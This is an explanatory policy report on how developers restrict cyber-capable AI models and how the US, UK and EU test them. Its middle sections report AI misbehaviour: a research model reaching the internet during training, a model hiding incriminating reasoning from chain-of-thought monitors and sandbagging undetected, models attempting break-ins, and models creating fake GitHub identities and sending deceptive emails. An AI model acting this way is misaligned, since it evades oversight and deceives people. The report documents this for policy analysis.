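On October 6, Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three. Each level covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and reduces the safeguards by a different amount. The table follows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorized break-ins, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
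| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum approved users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic had wanted better access controls before allowing high-risk dual-use work, and Red Team Access is its attempt to provide them. A penetration testing firm, which breaks into systems with permission, can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and a sample of recent work. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier.

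Vetting establishes who the applicant is, but an intruder could steal an approved user's login. Anthropic requires security measures such as multi-factor login and limits on how long access keys last. The two higher tiers have stricter requirements. Anthropic also keeps users' data by default, as it does for Fable 5.

Security firms need separate approval to use the models for clients. They can sell a service in which their own staff operate Claude and customers receive only finished, reviewed work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building Mythos into security tools that organizations already use. This could help a hospital that could not pass vetting as an attack team, without giving it a model that writes exploits on request.

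### How OpenAI released a Critical model

OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. In August 2026 it split the program into Blue and Red tiers and added a specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

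GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because OpenAI wanted to sell it to everyone. The company released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after first warning that it might be Critical. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, both during development and at release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards OpenAI used during development. The company encrypted copies of the model, required it to pass a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before internal use, and restricted its use for a period before giving more employees access. Monitors watched the model whenever it used tools and could call in a person to stop it. OpenAI paused any work with the model that didn't meet these conditions. It also delayed some training and did not restart one large run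 until August 28.

For Astra's release, OpenAI aimed to stop attackers from misusing the model and to stop the model from taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing.

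A model that fails on 8.5% of hostile prompts would be a weak barrier by itself. OpenAI ran the system card's jailbreak tests without the classifiers that ordinary users face, so the full system should do better. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when an account looks risky. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, ordinary users could get help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but not with creating exploits. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work first, with Daybreak Blue to follow.

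The evidence on unrequested actions is more mixed. OpenAI built tests to see whether a model would try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

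Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of that drop could come from Astra revealing less.

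OpenAI also found that Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. This matters little for Astra's own cyber rating, which is already the highest. But a developer that releases a future model because it scored below a threshold will need some assurance that the score reflects the model's real ability. OpenAI considered Astra less likely overall to break safety restrictions, and seems to have accepted weaker monitoring in exchange for a model that it expects to need monitoring less.

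By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and had rated both Critical. Three months earlier, no OpenAI model had ever been rated Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The rating no longer separates the models OpenAI will sell from those it won't, so release decisions depend on the company's reviews.

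### Release reviews and safety cases

OpenAI described its reviews of models on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves through research, use by employees, and release to outside users, and the company reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move.

OpenAI's main protection changes as a model moves from research to public release. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. Employees then use the model for real work with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation offers little protection at this stage, so OpenAI leans more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. For public release, it adds further safety tests and reviews alerts from employees' use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. After release, investigators look for misuse across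 several accounts, which a classifier that checks one conversation could miss. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also counts Daybreak as a safeguard, because it limits who can use the strongest abilities.

An incident in September shows why OpenAI stopped relying on isolation alone. A research model gained limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, and it now stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, not counting the time people take to decide.

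OpenAI wants to back such decisions with safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring this kind of documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training, not release. A safety case for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra would have to argue that the safeguards will hold against the public, which evidence about isolation in training cannot establish.

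### Open-weight release

Fable 5 and Astra each run on servers the developer controls, so the developer can change its decision about access later. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives up most of that control.

Nearly all of Anthropic's responses in June would have been impossible with an open-weight model. Anthropic couldn't have switched the model off, because users would have had their own copies. It could have published a new safety classifier, but attackers wouldn't have installed it. It also couldn't have sent blocked requests to a weaker model, searched 30 days of records for misuse, or reserved some abilities for approved organizations. Refusal training stays with the weights, but users can remove it with further training.

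An open-weight developer can't withdraw a model after release, so its release decision has to cover everything people will later do with the model. The right evidence for that decision is a test with the safeguards off, plus a margin for better tools. In July, Kimi K3 completed one of 10 attempts on a weakly defended test network. If someone builds a harness that raises this to five in 10, the developer can't stop people from using the model with it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could respond to the same improvement by tightening the safeguards.

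Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Defenders can run an open-weight model on confidential code without sending the code to another company or getting anyone's approval. The added harm may also be small if equally capable weights are already public, though each developer can use the previous release to justify its own. Delay is about the only form of staged access that open weights allow. A developer could keep some of the benefits of both restricted and open access by offering the model on its own servers first and publishing the weights later, once it has seen how people use the model and defenders have had time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

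Open weights also limit how long restrictions on other models can help. When it expanded Project Glasswing in June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. If they do, restrictions will mostly delay wider access to these capabilities.

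### Is limited access worth what it costs?

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The case for restricting access to selected defenders is that they can use this time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good models. The benefit depends on how many flaws they fix, since finding a flaw makes no one safer until it is fixed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws, not finding them.

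CyberScoop reports that users of Claude Security, a product that ran on the generally available Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 software vulnerabilities in three weeks, which supports wide access to defensive help. Writing a patch for a known flaw is also much less useful to an attacker than writing an exploit for an unknown one. Developers can reasonably restrict exploit writing while giving many more people help with repairs, and Anthropic's tiers partly do this.

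The access rules mainly burden those left without access. An independent tester with no company can get Defense Access from Anthropic but not Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A new firm has to wait a year or find other proof that it qualifies, while its larger competitors can use the better tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies, which used to compete mostly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak*, but the credits only help with the price, not with getting approved.

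The safeguards also interrupt harmless work. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its checks might stop long-running tasks, or tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic tells even approved users to expect some blocks on work their tier allows. Neither company gives a rate for these errors in those documents, so an outsider can't compare how much the safeguards hinder defenders with how many attacks they prevent.

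Vetting is also uneven. Anthropic reserves Specialized Access for teams that test systems such as power grids, reviews each application with the US government, and says that most infrastructure operators don't need it. But it is moving all existing Glasswing members into that tier, including many that joined to scan and repair their own software. Based on the announced numbers, the project has about 200 members. If each filled its 25 places, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access. Most of these organizations are probably trustworthy, but a newcomer doing the same work would face stricter vetting.

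Some customers are exempt from Anthropic's data retention rule and can keep the exemption for internal work under the program. Anthropic is building a system that would run its monitoring checks on data these customers store themselves. Until it is ready, the company will know less about what they do with its most capable models.

Finally, developers judge their own products. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group. Delaying Astra and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI sales, which is some evidence that the review process affects its decisions. But outsiders mostly hear about the delays, and can't tell whether the reviewers ever objected to a model that was released anyway. Both companies also earn money from restricted models, so they have a reason to sell access to approved customers rather than keep a model in-house.

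Outside grading provides a limited check on developers' release decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of external testers. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover a company's general practices, and a company with good practices can still release a model too early. To check a particular decision, an outsider would need to know what skilled testers got the public version to do with its safeguards on, how long it took them, and what the company's own reviewers advised.

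## How governments test models and act on the results

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's release decision, but a government might get access to the model before it comes out. President Trump set the US rules for this access in an executive order signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before his administration imposed export controls on Fable 5. Under the order, developers' cooperation is voluntary and the test is secret. Britain also relies on voluntary cooperation but publishes much more of what it finds, while the European Union imposes legal duties on developers, backed by fines.

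### Section 3 of the June 2 order

An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't by itself impose new duties on companies. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up a scheme that works roughly as follows:

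1. Officials develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that designation.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
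4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The order is slightly unclear about who decides what. It directs the three agencies to build the test and set the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interprets it as the decision about particular models, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both. Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interprets it as the decision about when to share the results with developers. The NSA has the leading role under all of these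 interpretations.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. If it planned to give the model to partners on July 1 and to everyone on August 1, the government could have it from June 1, two months before the public.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, and Sacks said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. Thirty days is plenty of time to run a test like Zero Energy but not to build one, so the NSA would need to prepare sufficiently hard tests before a model arrives.

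Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use Section 3 as their authority for a licensing rule. This is narrower than a ban on creating one, which is how Defense One describes it. Section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them to require a license for Fable 5. Section 5 also says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer probably couldn't rely on the licensing statement in court.

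Section 2 creates a clearinghouse through which government and industry coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government therefore wants some defenders to have the same models it considers most dangerous. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a central tension in US AI policy.

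### What the public can know about the benchmark

The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework, so many observers expected the framework to be made public. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

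Most of what is known comes from people briefed on an August 4 White House meeting. The table combines the order's text with their accounts, as reported in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| What does the benchmark measure? | "Advanced cyber capabilities"; the tests themselves are classified |
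| Where is the threshold? | Classified; officials tell developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Which models count? | Reportedly closed-source, state-of-the-art models that pose national security risks, with no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" |
| What do companies submit? | Reportedly a version as close to launch as possible |
| What are the conditions of the review? | Reportedly secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
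| Who are the trusted partners? | Not public |

It is unclear whose employees the limits cover. Nolan thinks they cover the developer's own staff, which would give the government some control over internal use. But the order also calls for protection against insider risk, which would be consistent with limits on government staff.

If the accounts are right, the designation depends on more than cyber capability, because if two models got the same benchmark score, only the closed one would count as covered. Nolan points out that this excludes the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which worry Washington most. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. Governments can test open-weight models without permission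 once the weights are public, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3, but by then it is too late to change the release.

There is limited evidence that the scheme is now operating. On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models". He didn't name any participating company, and Defense One noted that his remarks didn't establish that the early-access program was fully running. A week later, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued amid criticism of how little they had revealed about their testing. Around the start of October, Google said it was voluntarily giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. That access may not be part of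 the framework.

The hardest claim to check is VandeHei's (2026) report, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realized and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He names none of the models and doesn't explain how officials can reject a model under a voluntary scheme. The developers might have agreed to wait, or officials might have threatened to use some other power. The public also can't tell whether the benchmark influenced those decisions.

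### Can a voluntary scheme bind?

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argued on the day of the order that only half of the scheme is voluntary. "You can decline the program," he wrote, according to Breaking Defense. "You can't decline the label." His argument is strongest for models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any customer. For an unreleased model, the NSA would normally need the developer to provide it, so declining the program also makes the label harder to apply.

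The label doesn't trigger any legal duty under the order. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care once most of an industry joins. If a covered model contributed to a serious attack, a court might ask why its developer skipped a review its competitors accepted. Companies that don't join could also face informal pressure or damage to their reputation.

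The government has other ways to put pressure on developers that refuse to cooperate. It buys AI systems, helps choose the trusted partners, and used export controls against Fable 5 within days of the model's launch. A developer deciding in August whether to cooperate would have known all this. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes federal influence on AI as outside formal rulemaking, with few published standards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Nolan, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

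"Licensing regime" seems too strong a description on the public evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month after officials finished the framework, and by mid-November it had released two more models that it rated Critical. If a licensing regime exists, it doesn't keep every highly capable model off the market. An effect on release timing is more plausible, particularly if VandeHei's account is right.

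The classified criteria may bother developers more than the pressure to take part. Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can for a federal standard. A mandatory rule with published criteria could be easier for developers to accept, since they could plan for it and challenge mistakes. Foreign developers' own governments may also object if they send unreleased models to a US intelligence agency.

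Companies outside the scheme may also lose customers. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers worry customers will prefer closed models, believing the government has approved them. The order doesn't provide for any such approval, but if the government won't say what it tested or concluded, customers may take participation as a sign of quality.

### How much needs to be secret?

The order requires the benchmark to be classified but gives no reason. One good reason to hide at least the test material is to keep it out of models' training data, as Irregular does with its scenarios. The NSA may also want to test models against software vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, or against techniques it uses itself. Publishing those would help attackers and take away the agency's own advantage.

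The case for hiding the threshold is weaker but has some merit. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, or stop trying to improve the model's test performance once it got close. Foreign spies might also use a list of covered models to identify the ones most worth stealing.

VandeHei describes a related case in which temporary secrecy may have helped. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, though the models had not broken it. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all three paused. After months of private talks, the NSA issued a public warning and guidelines for moving to stronger encryption, so the secrecy ended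 once defenders had specific advice to act on.

None of this justifies withholding the whole framework. An attacker learns little from the rules on how long the government may keep a model, who may use it, or how an organization qualifies as a trusted partner. UK AISI's detailed report on Zero Energy also suggests that testers can publish results while keeping the test material secret.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, serve as independent assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The Federation also wants the standards agency NIST to publish the criteria for trusted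 partners. The research centers would help catch technical mistakes, but many of them work for the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

Independence from the NSA matters because the agency both defends US military networks and breaks into foreign ones. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA is already using a version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The agency might want to keep a software flaw secret if a model finds one during a review, while the software's maker would want to fix it. The order requires "appropriate" terms for how the government uses the models it receives, but those terms are supposed to be in the unpublished framework.

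The case for involving the NSA is still strong. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to red-team the top models. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports early access for intelligence agencies but also wants the Commerce Department to have a role. Before the order, the two sides had reportedly been at odds over who should test models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's readers that she would prefer a civilian agency whose work people can see and question.

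### What CAISI and the UK institute can do

CAISI is the closest US equivalent of that civilian tester. It is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, and tests models by agreement with their developers. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* describes the latest agreements as broader than those the Biden administration made with OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could affect how and when models reach the public.

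CAISI tests both capabilities, as in its Kimi K3 assessment, and safeguards, as in its examination of Fable 5. In June the letter from Senator Budd's office raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. The Kimi K3 assessment came out the following month, so any such instruction can't have covered all of CAISI's findings. But publication of an assessment of a Chinese open-weight model is little evidence of whether CAISI may still publish results for unreleased American models.

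CAISI can't stop a release itself, but its findings can lead another part of the Commerce Department to impose export controls. The Fable 5 order left the department's legal power to do so in doubt.

UK AISI runs a similar range of tests, including single puzzles, whole attacks and attempts to jailbreak a model's safeguards. It publishes far more detail about named models than the NSA does, so people in the United States can learn more from it about the cyber abilities of American models. When the British government founded the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. The institute can test unreleased models only if developers agree to provide access.

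The institute's influence on releases is hard to judge. It found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The Zero Energy results appeared on December 1, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. A developer may change a model after hearing the institute's findings in private. Such a change could matter more than anything in a public report, but outsiders would seldom know about it.

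Government testing can also cause harm. Nolan reports that models went beyond the scope of the institute's own tests in ways that included creating fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 caused most of these events. The institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring. Some companies have failed to contain their own models, and a government that takes custody of unreleased models needs to contain them at least as well as the companies that built them.

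### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that developers should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cybersecurity risks, and prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks these controls, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

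*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to form their internal teams and each hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by January 31. An auditor hired on time may therefore have no minimum standards to check against for the first month. No date has been set for finishing an audit.

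An auditor would help most with cyber risk by checking the jailbreak tests that outsiders can't see, but the reported terms don't require this. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without assessing whether its cyber threshold is sensible. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, but it gives the government no way to penalize a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor.

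### Cyber offence in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names "cyber offence" as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. It defines the risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model could do this by greatly lowering the barriers for attackers or greatly increasing the damage they can do. Unlike many company thresholds, the definition covers help for experts as clearly as help for beginners. Its examples include automatically finding software vulnerabilities and generating exploits, so it can cover a model that doesn't complete a whole intrusion.

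Companies that sign the Code agree to define measurable levels of risk based on a model's capabilities, test the model against them, and send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. They choose the levels themselves, so two signatories could set different thresholds for dangerous cyber capability, though each would have to explain its choice to a regulator.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find, whether or not they sign the Code. Following the Code is one way to show compliance, and a company that hasn't signed has to show it by other means. Ropes & Gray notes that compliance is more complicated for international companies because the EU regime is mandatory and the American one is voluntary.

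The Act also designates models very differently from the June 2 order. It presumes that a model belongs in its top class, models with systemic risk, if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training compute is a crude measure of cyber capability, but a developer can work out before training starts whether its model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class, and the European Commission must publish a list of the models that do. The US order provides for neither an appeal nor a list. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk, so a powerful open-weight model offered in Europe can fall under the same duties as a closed one.

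As adopted in 2024, the Act let the Commission start enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. By comparison, California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses.

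The EU can enforce the duty to assess and reduce cyber risk, but it can't fail a model for reaching a particular score, because the law doesn't set a limit. Developers also don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. How well enforcement works depends largely on whether the Commission has enough technical staff to challenge a company's own assessment, and on how soon it acts. Using its power to recall an open-weight model would do little once the weights were public.
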